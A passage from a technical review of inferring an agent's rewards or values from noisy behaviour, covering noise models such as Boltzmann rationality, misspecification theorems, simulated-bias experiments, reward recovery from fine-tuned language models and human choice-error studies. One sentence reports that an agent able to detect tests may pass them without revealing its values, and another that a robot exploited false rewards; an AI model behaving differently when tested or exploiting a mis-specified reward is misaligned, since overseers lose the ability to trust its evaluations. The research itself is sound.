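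If an analyst assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption leads to wrong conclusions about the agent's preferences. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action sometimes, so an analyst who assumes it takes only optimal actions has to conclude that all actions are equally good and the agent has no preferences. Optimal behaviour reveals only which actions are best in each state, and each possible pattern of best actions corresponds to exactly one class of reward functions with the same optimal policies. Even a subtler mistake therefore leads the analyst to the wrong class if the true model produces a different pattern from the assumed one. When the assumption is correct, the analyst still cannot learn the order of all policies. With two states and three actions, there are only 49 possible patterns of best actions but infinitely many ways to order the policies.

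| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the order of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the order is ambiguous even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | A wrong λ, if the true λ is the same in every state |
| Maximal causal entropy | A set with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for randomness, if the true weight is the same throughout |

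### When λ varies

The requirement that λ be the same in every state is easy to violate. Suppose an agent answers short questions about familiar goods with λ = 2 and long questions about unfamiliar goods with λ = 0.5, and an analyst fits a logit model with λ = 1 to both.

| | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 1.5 |
| True λ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share choosing the better option | 88% | 68% |
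| Gap inferred with λ = 1 | 2 | 0.75 |

The analyst correctly identifies the better option in each question but misjudges which question matters more to the agent. A machine that could satisfy the agent on only one of them would choose the short question, and the agent would lose 0.5. In general, the inferred ratio of two gaps is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two precisions. Here the long question's gap is 1.5 times as large, so the order reverses when λ is more than 1.5 times as high on the short question.

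The analyst can't detect the problem from the two questions alone, but a third comparison that links them can expose it, as with unequal error variances. If the short question compares A with B and the long one compares B with C, the true gap between A and C is 2.5. At λ = 0.5 the agent picks A over C 78% of the time, but the analyst's model predicts 94%.

The same arithmetic applies when precision differs between agents. Suppose one person prefers policy X to policy Y by 1 and answers with λ = 2, while another prefers Y to X by 1.5 and answers with λ = 0.5. If their utilities are on a common scale, Y is better overall by 0.5. An analyst who assumes λ = 1 for both would wrongly conclude that X is better by 1.25.

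Differences between types of feedback cause a similar error. A developer might learn the weights of some reward features from people's comparisons between two outputs, and the weights of other features from their demonstrations of a task. If people make comparisons with λ = 2 and give demonstrations with λ = 0.5, using a single λ for both inflates the weights learned from comparisons by a factor of four relative to the others.

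Finally, a constant λ can matter when the analyst starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rewards are plausible before seeing any data. Choices depend on λ times reward, but the prior describes reward alone, so it fixes the scale that the scaling argument leaves free. Suppose the prior for each reward gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the better option 500 times out of 625 on one question, and 9 times out of 10 on another. If the analyst assumes λ = 1, the most probable gaps are 1.37 and 1.24, so the first question has the larger estimated gap. With λ = 3, they are 0.46 and 0.66, so the second does. Ten choices are weak evidence, so the prior pulls the estimate from them towards zero. It pulls less when λ is high, because a high λ implies small gaps, which are already likely under the prior. With unlimited data on both questions, the prior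 would no longer affect the order.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate use τ for the transition dynamics (the probabilities of the possible next states), not for the sampling temperature of a language model. Their proof that no standard model is robust to a wrong τ therefore concerns errors about what actions lead to, not errors about noise. The parameter they call a temperature is β, which multiplies Q and is therefore the precision λ.

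The same result provably holds for the discount rate γ. If the analyst has γ wrong, then assuming optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy does not guarantee even the right optimal policies, unless the agent's actions never affect the next state.

Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 0, or take a detour that gives a reward of 96 at once and −100 one step later. Its discount factor is 0.95 per step, so the detour is worth 96 − 95 = 1 to it. The agent makes no further choices once on the detour, so its behaviour reveals that the detour is worth 1, but not how that total divides between the two rewards. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could infer rewards of 91 and −100, since 91 − 90 = 1. At the agent's real discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth 91 − 95 = −4. A machine that maximised the inferred reward with the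 correct discount factor would avoid the detour, although the agent prefers it.

A wrong assumption about the dynamics causes the same problem across outcomes instead of time. Suppose an action leads to each of two outcomes half the time, but the analyst believes the first has a probability of 60%. The analyst correctly infers from the agent's behaviour that the action is worth 1. Rewards of 11 for the first outcome and −14 for the second fit that value under the analyst's probabilities, because 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 14 = 1. Under the true probabilities, the same rewards make the action worth −1.5.

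In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct reward, but they left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. The paper measures how far apart two reward functions are by first removing differences due to potential shaping, redistribution and scale, then taking half the Euclidean distance between what remains. The result is 0 if the two functions order all policies identically, and 1 if they order them in exactly opposite ways.

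If the assumed discount rate or dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. An analyst could guarantee 0.5 while ignoring the data, by reporting a reward of zero everywhere, which is at exactly that distance from any agent with preferences. In the detour example, an assumed rate of 0.949 can still cause the same mistake if the rewards are large enough. A gain of 4,746 and a cost of 5,000 have a net discounted value of 1 at the assumed rate and −4 at the true one.

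Another theorem in the same paper covers small errors in the observed policy from any source, such as sampling error. If a model turns similar rewards into similar policies, as Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy do, then a tiny error in the policy can lead to an inferred reward that ranks policies in almost the opposite order. The simplest case is an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options. With λ = 1, it chooses the first option 50.5% of the time if that option's reward is 0.02 higher, and 49.5% of the time if it is 0.02 lower, so an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Requiring the reward function to have a fixed size does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can make rewards large without making the agent care more about its choices.

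These results also show that, even with a correct model, a reward inferred in one environment may not give the right optimal policies in an environment with different dynamics or a different discount rate. This is because the original behaviour does not determine how value is divided between early and late rewards, or between outcomes. For agents with hyperbolic or other non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate (2025) found that even a correct model of the agent is generally not enough to infer its reward well enough to identify the right optimal policy.

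When a language model chooses between two certain, immediate outcomes, the analyst doesn't need to make assumptions about discounting or transitions. If the options describe delayed or uncertain outcomes, the analyst has to assume how the model's answers weigh delay and what probabilities they reflect, and either assumption could be wrong.

### Inferring rationality and reward together

Instead of assuming a noise model, the analyst could try to learn it from the same behaviour as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails without further assumptions. They model the link between reward and behaviour as a planner, which is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. They then ask which combinations of planner and reward fit if the analyst knows the policy and the environment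 perfectly.

Every reward function fits every policy if the analyst may choose the planner, which is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. This is because the analyst can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. For example, an agent that always orders tea instead of coffee may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and reliably choose the opposite of what it wants, or have no preference and order tea by habit.

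Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because a planner can specify what the agent does in each of them. By contrast, data from several environments can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning when the analyst knows the behavioural model, according to a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite.

The logit model has a small version of the same problem. Its choice probabilities depend on the product λ × u, which stays the same if both λ and u change sign. An analyst therefore cannot use one-off choices to distinguish an agent that tends to choose what it values from an agent with the opposite values that tends to avoid what it values. The scaling argument works only because the analyst assumes that λ is positive, which they cannot confirm from choices.

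A machine that acts on the agent's behalf also cannot guarantee a small loss by hedging across the possible reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its loss is at least half the maximum possible loss under some reward function that fits the data.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The argument has three steps:

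1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate the policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short addition to a program for the policy turns it into a program for a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs this policy with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
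3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

Reversing the sign of the true reward and making the planner reverse it back only slightly lengthens the description of the two, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the true reward to its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on how the question is worded.

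The proof leaves open how short a "short addition" is, which depends on the programming language. One reviewer on the NIPS 2018 page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that the submitted version put no upper limit on this length and relied on a strong assumption about the complexity of biases. The reviewer later found the reply about the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The length still matters, because a standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program, so a difference of only 10 bits favours the simpler hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1.

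The conjecture is also weak because the complexity of human biases shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they have to be built from the policy.

The argument might also prove too much, because a similar one would apply to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists find simplicity useful. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can test a theory by its predictions, whereas the competing pairs here all predict the same behaviour and disagree only about which parts of it are mistakes.

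The sign problem is the hardest part of the argument to avoid. An instruction to minimise a reward is as short as an instruction to maximise it, so simplicity alone gives no general reason to think that agents pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions. A noise model is one way to state an assumption of this kind.

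An agent that can detect tests creates a further ambiguity about its values. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that passing a finite set of behavioural tests then narrows the agent's values down only to a class of hypotheses that all predict the same test results.

### Errors flexible enough to fit anything

Economists studying games faced a related problem. They knew the payoffs, but people in experiments often departed from perfectly rational play. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, which adds random errors to each player's expected payoffs. Each player picks the action with the highest total, and their expectations about the others match how the others actually behave. The model became popular because it fits how people play in these experiments.

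A good fit is not always evidence for quantal response equilibrium. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, unless the analyst restricts the distribution of errors enough, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game in which each player makes one choice without seeing the others'. Even some restrictions that look strong are not enough to prevent this.

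Lopsided errors, like those in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example, can explain why a player usually chooses the lower-paying action. Suppose that, given how the others play, action A pays 1 more than action B, but the player chooses B 80% of the time. An error that adds 2 to B's perceived payoff 80% of the time and subtracts 8 the other 20% averages zero and produces exactly this behaviour. The analyst can repeat this for every player, taking the others' observed behaviour as given, and the result satisfies the definition of equilibrium.

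Someone inferring values doesn't know the payoffs either, so a good fit is even weaker evidence. A strict noise model can be wrong, but data can at least contradict it. Haile and colleagues also discuss how to test quantal response equilibrium by adding assumptions. For example, specifying logit errors with a single λ rules out the player above, because a logit player would have to choose A more than half the time.

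### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a single problematic pair of reward functions makes a model non-robust, even if the analyst would infer nearly every other reward almost correctly. The detour example fails only because the inferred reward contains a large gain and a large cost that almost cancel. An algorithm that favoured small rewards could infer a reward of 1 for taking the detour and 0 afterwards, which would correctly predict that the agent prefers the detour at any discount rate.

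Skalse and Abate describe how prior knowledge could turn the worst-case results into probabilistic ones. Suppose the true reward has at least a 95% probability of belonging to some set of plausible rewards, and the algorithm chooses only from that set whenever something in it fits. If the assumed model is robust for all rewards in the set, the inferred reward is close enough with at least 95% probability. In an extreme case where only one transition carries any reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong one does no harm. Such a set is hard to justify for a person or a language model, whose real reward function may lie outside it.

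The reassuring result about λ requires the agent to follow the logit rule with one λ throughout, and all of Skalse and Abate's guarantees assume that the analyst knows the policy exactly. Proofs cannot establish how often these conditions fail in practice, or how large the resulting errors usually are.

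## Tests where the true reward is known

Researchers can measure how large the errors usually are by simulating an agent that pursues a reward they chose, but with a known flaw. They then infer a reward from the agent's behaviour and compare it with the one they chose. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain that they simulated people instead of recruiting them because experimenters can't choose a volunteer's irrationalities and don't know the volunteer's true reward, so they have nothing to check an inference against.

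### Agents with planted biases

Chan and colleagues built their agents from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for planning. It sets the value of a state to the value of the best action there, and an action's value is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Repeating the update until the values settle gives the optimal policy. Changing one part of the update gives an agent with a particular bias, and a parameter sets how strong the bias is.

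| Bias | What the agent does differently |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Averages over actions with weights exp(λ × value) instead of taking the best, and chooses by the logit rule |
| Illusion of control | Raises the transition probabilities to a power n, so that a high n makes the world look predictable |
| Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Responds to the logarithm of gains and losses, and gives losses a different weight |
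| Extremal | Cares about the highest reward along the way instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Discounts the future more steeply than the task does |
| Short horizon | Plans only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

The test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states could each have one of four reward levels, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The analyst saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to give each reward function a probability. The score was the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower is better. An analyst who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 reward functions as equally likely would score ln 64 = 4.16.

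If the analyst knew the agent's bias and its exact strength and had enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the agent's behaviour revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational agent's did. For example, suppose there is one state with two actions, where the first gives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the second gives none. A rational agent always takes the first, so its behaviour is the same in all three cases. A Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the analyst can infer the reward from the frequency.

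The effect also appeared in a driving simulator. A driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the analyst had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers differed in how many steps ahead they planned, and the analyst knew the number for each driver.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction) | Return from optimising the inferred reward (1 = best possible) |
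|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever weight they put on speed, so the analyst did no better than guessing at random among the four possible weights. Short-sighted drivers who put enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake, which let the analyst identify the weight.

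The last two columns come from a different algorithm, which returns a single best estimate. With seven-step drivers, its estimate barely resembled the true reward, yet a car that optimised it still earned 86% of the best possible return. Good driving is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has found what the driver cares about. These figures overstate the algorithm's performance, because its search started from the true weights.

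### When the analyst assumes the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues next had the analyst treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational with λ = 10. In both the random problems and the driving simulator, the loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases under the right model. Inference could even do worse than the prior, which ignores the behaviour altogether.

A five-by-five grid illustrates the problem. Two cells give rewards between 0 and 4, holes give a reward of −10, and the agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead doesn't account for the reward at the top of the grid, so it heads for the one at the bottom, whatever the top one is worth. An analyst who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational wrongly infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, since such an agent would not otherwise take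 that path.

An approximately right model often avoided most of the harm. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An analyst who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a short planning horizon, often did much better too.

Some of the damage may come from the high λ rather than the wrong type of bias. Suppose an action loses 1 unit of Q against its alternative under the true reward but gains 1 unit under a rival reward. Seeing that action once raises the odds of the rival by a factor of about 22,000 if λ = 10, but only 2.7 if λ = 1. An analyst who assumed a low λ would still misread the short-sighted agent, but with much less confidence. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Since the comparison fixed λ at 10, it can't separate the two causes.

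### Estimating λ instead of assuming it

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether estimating λ for each type of feedback helps. Their simulated robot had to learn how much a person valued cells of different colours in a grid. The person gave demonstrations, compared two routes, or chose when to stop the robot.

In a calibration phase, the person gave 20 pieces of feedback while pursuing four rewards already specified for the robot. This left λ as the only unknown in the logit formula, so the robot could pick the value that made the feedback most probable. It then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and used them to evaluate 1,000 candidate rewards.

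When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated λ led to clearly better decisions than the default of 1, and to about the same decisions as the true λ. Estimating λ also helped when people had systematic biases that no value of λ describes exactly, both in simulation and in a study with real participants. The best type of feedback also depended on λ. Even when both types had the same λ, the robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations if λ was low, and less if it was high.

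The proof that a constant error in λ is harmless does not apply here, because the robot had only five answers and a fixed list of candidates, so λ determined how much each answer changed its beliefs.

Overestimating λ did more harm than underestimating it, because it made the robot treat the person's mistakes as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low. Their argument that a low guess is safe even if the person never errs doesn't hold in general, because it relies on the true reward explaining the feedback at least as well as any other candidate. If one candidate reward puts A ahead of B by 1 and another puts it ahead by 2, a choice of A always favours the second, even when the first is true.

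Newer work supports the advice to guess a low λ. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of four true values of λ with the same four assumed values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With little data, assuming a λ below the true one gave the best results. Overall, a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate.

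Their main tests measured how much error remains when the algorithm is given the correct λ. In 100 random grids, the algorithm saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each. Its 90% ranges for a cell's reward contained the true value 90% of the time. The ranges from an older approximate method contained it only 52% of the time, so that method was overconfident even with the right noise model. A slow method that samples from the exact answer produced policies that earned 75% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. Most of the shortfall came from the shortage of data, since this method had the right noise model and its calculations were nearly exact.

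*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates utility and the amount of noise together from choices between gambles, without a calibration phase. It assumes Gumbel errors and a utility function that rises at a non-increasing rate. Choices determine only the product of λ and utility, but Chen and Liu fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. If the fitted product rises by 5 between those outcomes, λ must be 5. They also prove bounds on the estimation error for a finite number of choices, but the proofs rely on the Gumbel assumption and don't cover the case where the link function is wrong. Because the range of utility is fixed, the estimates can't show whether one agent cares more about the outcomes than another.

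### How fast the error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how error in the inferred reward grows as the assumed model gets gradually worse. They measured how wrong the model was by the KL divergence between the true and assumed models, which is the average log ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the agent's actions and is zero if they agree.

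In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any data there is a possible true model that is almost identical to the assumed one and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, but leaves a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know whether it prefers low or high numbers. It picks 1, so the analyst infers that it prefers high numbers. But the agent might prefer low numbers and have a fixation on an interval next to 1 that is too narrow to change its overall behaviour much. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the fixation has to coincide with the actions in the data.

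They also prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. The log probability of any action, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error.

Logit and probit meet this condition over any limited range of utility gaps, but logit with a tremble can break it. The probability of choosing an option levels off at ω/2 as the gap against it grows, so the falling curve bends upwards. The limit can also be loose. For a logit agent with λ = 1 and gaps of up to 4.60 in either direction, c is about 0.01, so an average divergence of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.45 in the gap.

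Hong and colleagues apply the result to agents with wrong beliefs about the dynamics or an unusual discount rate, and find that the limit shrinks in proportion to the analyst's mistake. Skalse and Abate prove that tiny mistakes of the same kinds can lead to badly wrong rewards. The two findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the behaviour determines the reward parameters uniquely. That assumption fails in the earlier detour example, where the agent's choice fixes only the combined value of an early reward and a late one.

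In each of their experiments, the reward had one unknown number. In three grid worlds, the agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and the analyst had to infer the goal's value. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a version of Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

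They then recruited ten people to play the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumes skilled play could place the pad too close to the middle. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the imitation policy into a nearly optimal model, the inferred pad position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model straight towards the policy that generated the data. A researcher who doesn't know that policy might fix one fault in the model while introducing another.

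### Many similar options

The logit model also has a problem with routes and movements, because many of them are nearly the same, as the red bus and blue bus were. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which adding more options on the right sharply reduces the probability of going left under the Boltzmann model. The paper proposes an alternative model, LESS, that avoids this drop, and tests it on people's demonstrations for a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom.

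The logit formula gives the size of the distortion. Suppose a person has one route on the left and nine almost identical ones on the right, and values all ten equally. The logit model predicts that they will go left 10% of the time. If they instead choose a side first and go left half the time, they take the left route nine times as often as each route on the right. With λ = 1, the analyst infers that the left route's utility is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 higher, although the true difference is zero.

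This crowding can arise when an analyst treats a language model's free text as a choice among all possible texts, because there may be hundreds of ways to word one answer and only a few ways to word another. A questionnaire with only two options avoids the problem.

### Learning the link from examples

An analyst can avoid choosing a noise model by collecting behaviour from many tasks with known rewards and training a network to predict reward from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and proves that, with enough data, a sufficiently flexible network and successful training, the predictions approach the best that the behaviour allows.

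They tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to reach a point or pick up and place an object. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. In one pick-and-place test, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods made no progress.

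The network handled consistent mistakes more easily than random ones. Some demonstrators always reached for a wrong position that depended on the goal in a fixed way, and the network learned to reverse this pattern and recover the goal. The labelled rewards supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann proved is missing from behaviour alone.

The method needs many labels. When demonstrators circled around the wrong position, performance with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task fell to 50% on reaching and 2% on pick-and-place. When the labels left out parts of the environment, the robot sometimes found and exploited false rewards in those parts.

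The guarantee's main requirement is that behaviour in training and in use come from the same distribution. To apply the method to a language model's values, a researcher would need many models whose values are known and which make the same kinds of errors as the model under study.

### Language models with a known training reward

Developers can train language models on a known reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a separate toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then tried to recover this reward by comparing each trained model's text with text from its untrained baseline.

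For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the baseline and treated the trained model's completion as the chosen one. They fitted a reward using the Bradley-Terry model, which is logit for pairs, with λ fixed in advance. The reward was a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text. They estimated a probability distribution over the weights to measure how much ambiguity remained.

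The trained model never actually chose between the two texts, so it isn't obvious that a model of choice applies. There is a case for it, however. The training maximised expected reward minus a penalty, some constant k times the model's divergence from a reference model. If the reference is the baseline and training reaches its optimum, then

P(text from trained model) is proportional to P(text from baseline) × exp(reward / k)

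If we draw one text from each model without knowing which is which, the odds that the first text came from the trained model are exp([reward of first − reward of second] / k), because the baseline probabilities cancel. This is exactly the logit model with λ = 1/k. The formula holds only approximately in practice, because training may stop short of the optimum and the sampling procedure in these experiments cut off unlikely tokens.

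Bou and colleagues scored recovery in several ways:

| Measure | Toxicity, 1 billion parameters | Toxicity, 8 billion | Helpfulness, 1 billion | Helpfulness, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the trained model's text gets the higher reward | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Chance that the inferred reward ranks a good text above a bad one | 83% | 92% | 70% | 70% |

The first measure captures any difference between the two models' texts, including differences in style unrelated to toxicity. The second comes closer to testing whether the method found the training reward.

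In a stricter test, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline using the inferred reward. They divided the data into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. With the reward from the first round, the 1-billion-parameter model produced non-toxic but meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did and left the text fluent.

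It is harder to judge how much ambiguity remained. Bou and colleagues report the log determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which measures its overall spread. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round of fitting and −897 after five sequential rounds. The model's internal representations have 2,048 dimensions, so if the reward has one weight per dimension, the typical standard deviation of a weight was only about 16% smaller after five rounds. Accuracy on pairs was no better, at 75.2% after five rounds compared with 76.0% after one. A narrower distribution also isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since a wrong noise model can make an analyst increasingly sure of a wrong reward.

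They tried only one noise model and one value of λ. The choice of λ doesn't change the ranking of texts, but it could affect the retraining test. If the assumed λ is half the true one, the inferred reward is about twice as large, and training with the same k effectively halves the penalty. The new model would then drift further from its baseline unless the developer rescaled the reward.

All five researchers had earlier worked on *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), by Joselowitz and colleagues, which used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the training goals of language models. Bou and colleagues credit it with uncovering inconsistent preferences, but say it only estimated a reward and left the ambiguity unresolved.

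### Planted errors and real ones

In all of these studies, the errors come from a source that the researchers chose or could observe. Real people can have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ghosal and colleagues and Hong and colleagues came closer to reality by giving real people a known goal. But someone choosing between two careers, unlike someone landing a spacecraft on an assigned pad, may be unsure what they want, and that uncertainty could produce a different pattern of errors.

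Calibration depends on people making similar errors in both tasks. If they pursue assigned goals more precisely than they answer questions about their own values, an analyst who uses λ from the first task for the second will set it too high. The inferred reward gaps will then be too small if there are many answers, and the analyst will trust each answer too much if there are only a few.

Language models raise the same difficulty. Bou and colleagues' pairs vary because of random sampling and incomplete training. A model that answers "A" or "B" to a question about its preferences may also respond to the order of the options or the wording of the prompt, and their test included no such errors. A model may also have learned to value something other than its training reward. For example, a model rewarded for avoiding toxicity could have learned to avoid certain words. An accurate method would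 then infer a reward for avoiding those words, and the researchers would count the difference as a failure to recover the training reward.

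## What repeated-choice experiments show about human error

Researchers can't introduce an error of known size into a person's choices, so economists have mostly looked for errors by asking people the same question more than once. In a typical question, the person chooses between two gambles for money. At the end of the session, the experimenter usually draws one question at random and plays out the gamble the person chose, so every answer could affect the payment.

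### How often people change their answers

Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, asked 92 people 45 questions twice each. In 40 of the questions, neither gamble dominated the other. Loomes and colleagues returned to these data in 2010 and counted 676 changed answers in 3,680 repetitions of those 40 questions, or 18.4%. This is near the bottom of the 15% to 30% range they give for such experiments.

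The switching rate is higher than the error rate. If a person answers wrongly with probability e, independently each time, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A switching rate of 18.4% then corresponds to an error rate of about 10%, and switching rates from 15% to 30% correspond to error rates from 8% to 18%.

Errors of this size matter because economists test expected-utility theory with pairs of questions that should get matching answers. In a well-known case, many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question divides both chances of winning by four, which divides the gap in expected utility by four but doesn't change its sign. Someone who follows the theory should therefore choose the 3,000 both times or the 4,000 both times. But if they err 10% of the time on each question, their answers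 will mismatch about 18% of the time, so mismatches alone are weak evidence against the theory. Analysts also have to check whether the mismatches lean in one direction, and they need a noise model to work out how far error could make them lean.

Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested six restrictions on choice probabilities, using data from questions of the same type. Two held up, one for pooled data and one for individuals. The data supported none of the assumptions about how people differ from each other. Those assumptions allow analysts to draw strong conclusions from pooled choices, so without them economists can't justify treating a group as one noisy person.

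### The winning theory depends on the assumed error

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, compared theories of risky choice on 23 data sets with several thousand choices, assuming the same constant error rate for everyone. Four theories offered the best trade between fit and simplicity:

- Expected value, in which people care only about the average payoff.
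- Expected utility.
- Prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities.
- Mixed fanning, in which people grow more cautious as poor gambles improve and less cautious as good ones do.

How the theories ranked depended heavily on the questions. Expected utility fitted poorly when the two gambles had different possible outcomes, and better when the outcomes were the same.

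Hey and Orme asked 80 people 100 questions, then asked them the same questions again several days later, with the order shuffled and the left and right gambles swapped. They assumed normally distributed noise and fitted 11 theories to each person separately. For many people, they could not show that several of the more elaborate theories improved on expected utility. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, point out that fitting each person separately takes more answers than researchers can always collect.

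The two studies used different data and different noise models, and only one pooled people, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the noise model. Carbone and Hey isolated it by fitting both noise models to Hey and Orme's data. They combined each noise model with nine theories of preference and fitted every combination for 80 people on three data sets (each session alone and both together), which made 4,320 fitted models. The table shows how many of the 80 people each noise model fitted better when both sessions were combined.

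| Theory of preference | Normal noise fits better | Constant error fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 28 | 52 |
| Expected utility | 46 | 34 |
| Regret theory (people anticipate regretting the gamble they turned down) | 63 | 17 |
| Rank-dependent utility (people distort the chances of doing at least as well as each outcome), one version | 32 | 48 |

From the same answers, an analyst who believes in regret theory would conclude that noise is normally distributed, while one who believes in this version of rank-dependent utility would conclude that people err at a constant rate. The assumed noise model also affects how well a theory fits. After a penalty for extra parameters, rank-dependent utility with constant error ranked first among the 18 combinations of theory and noise model for 25 people, but with normal noise it ranked first for only 6.

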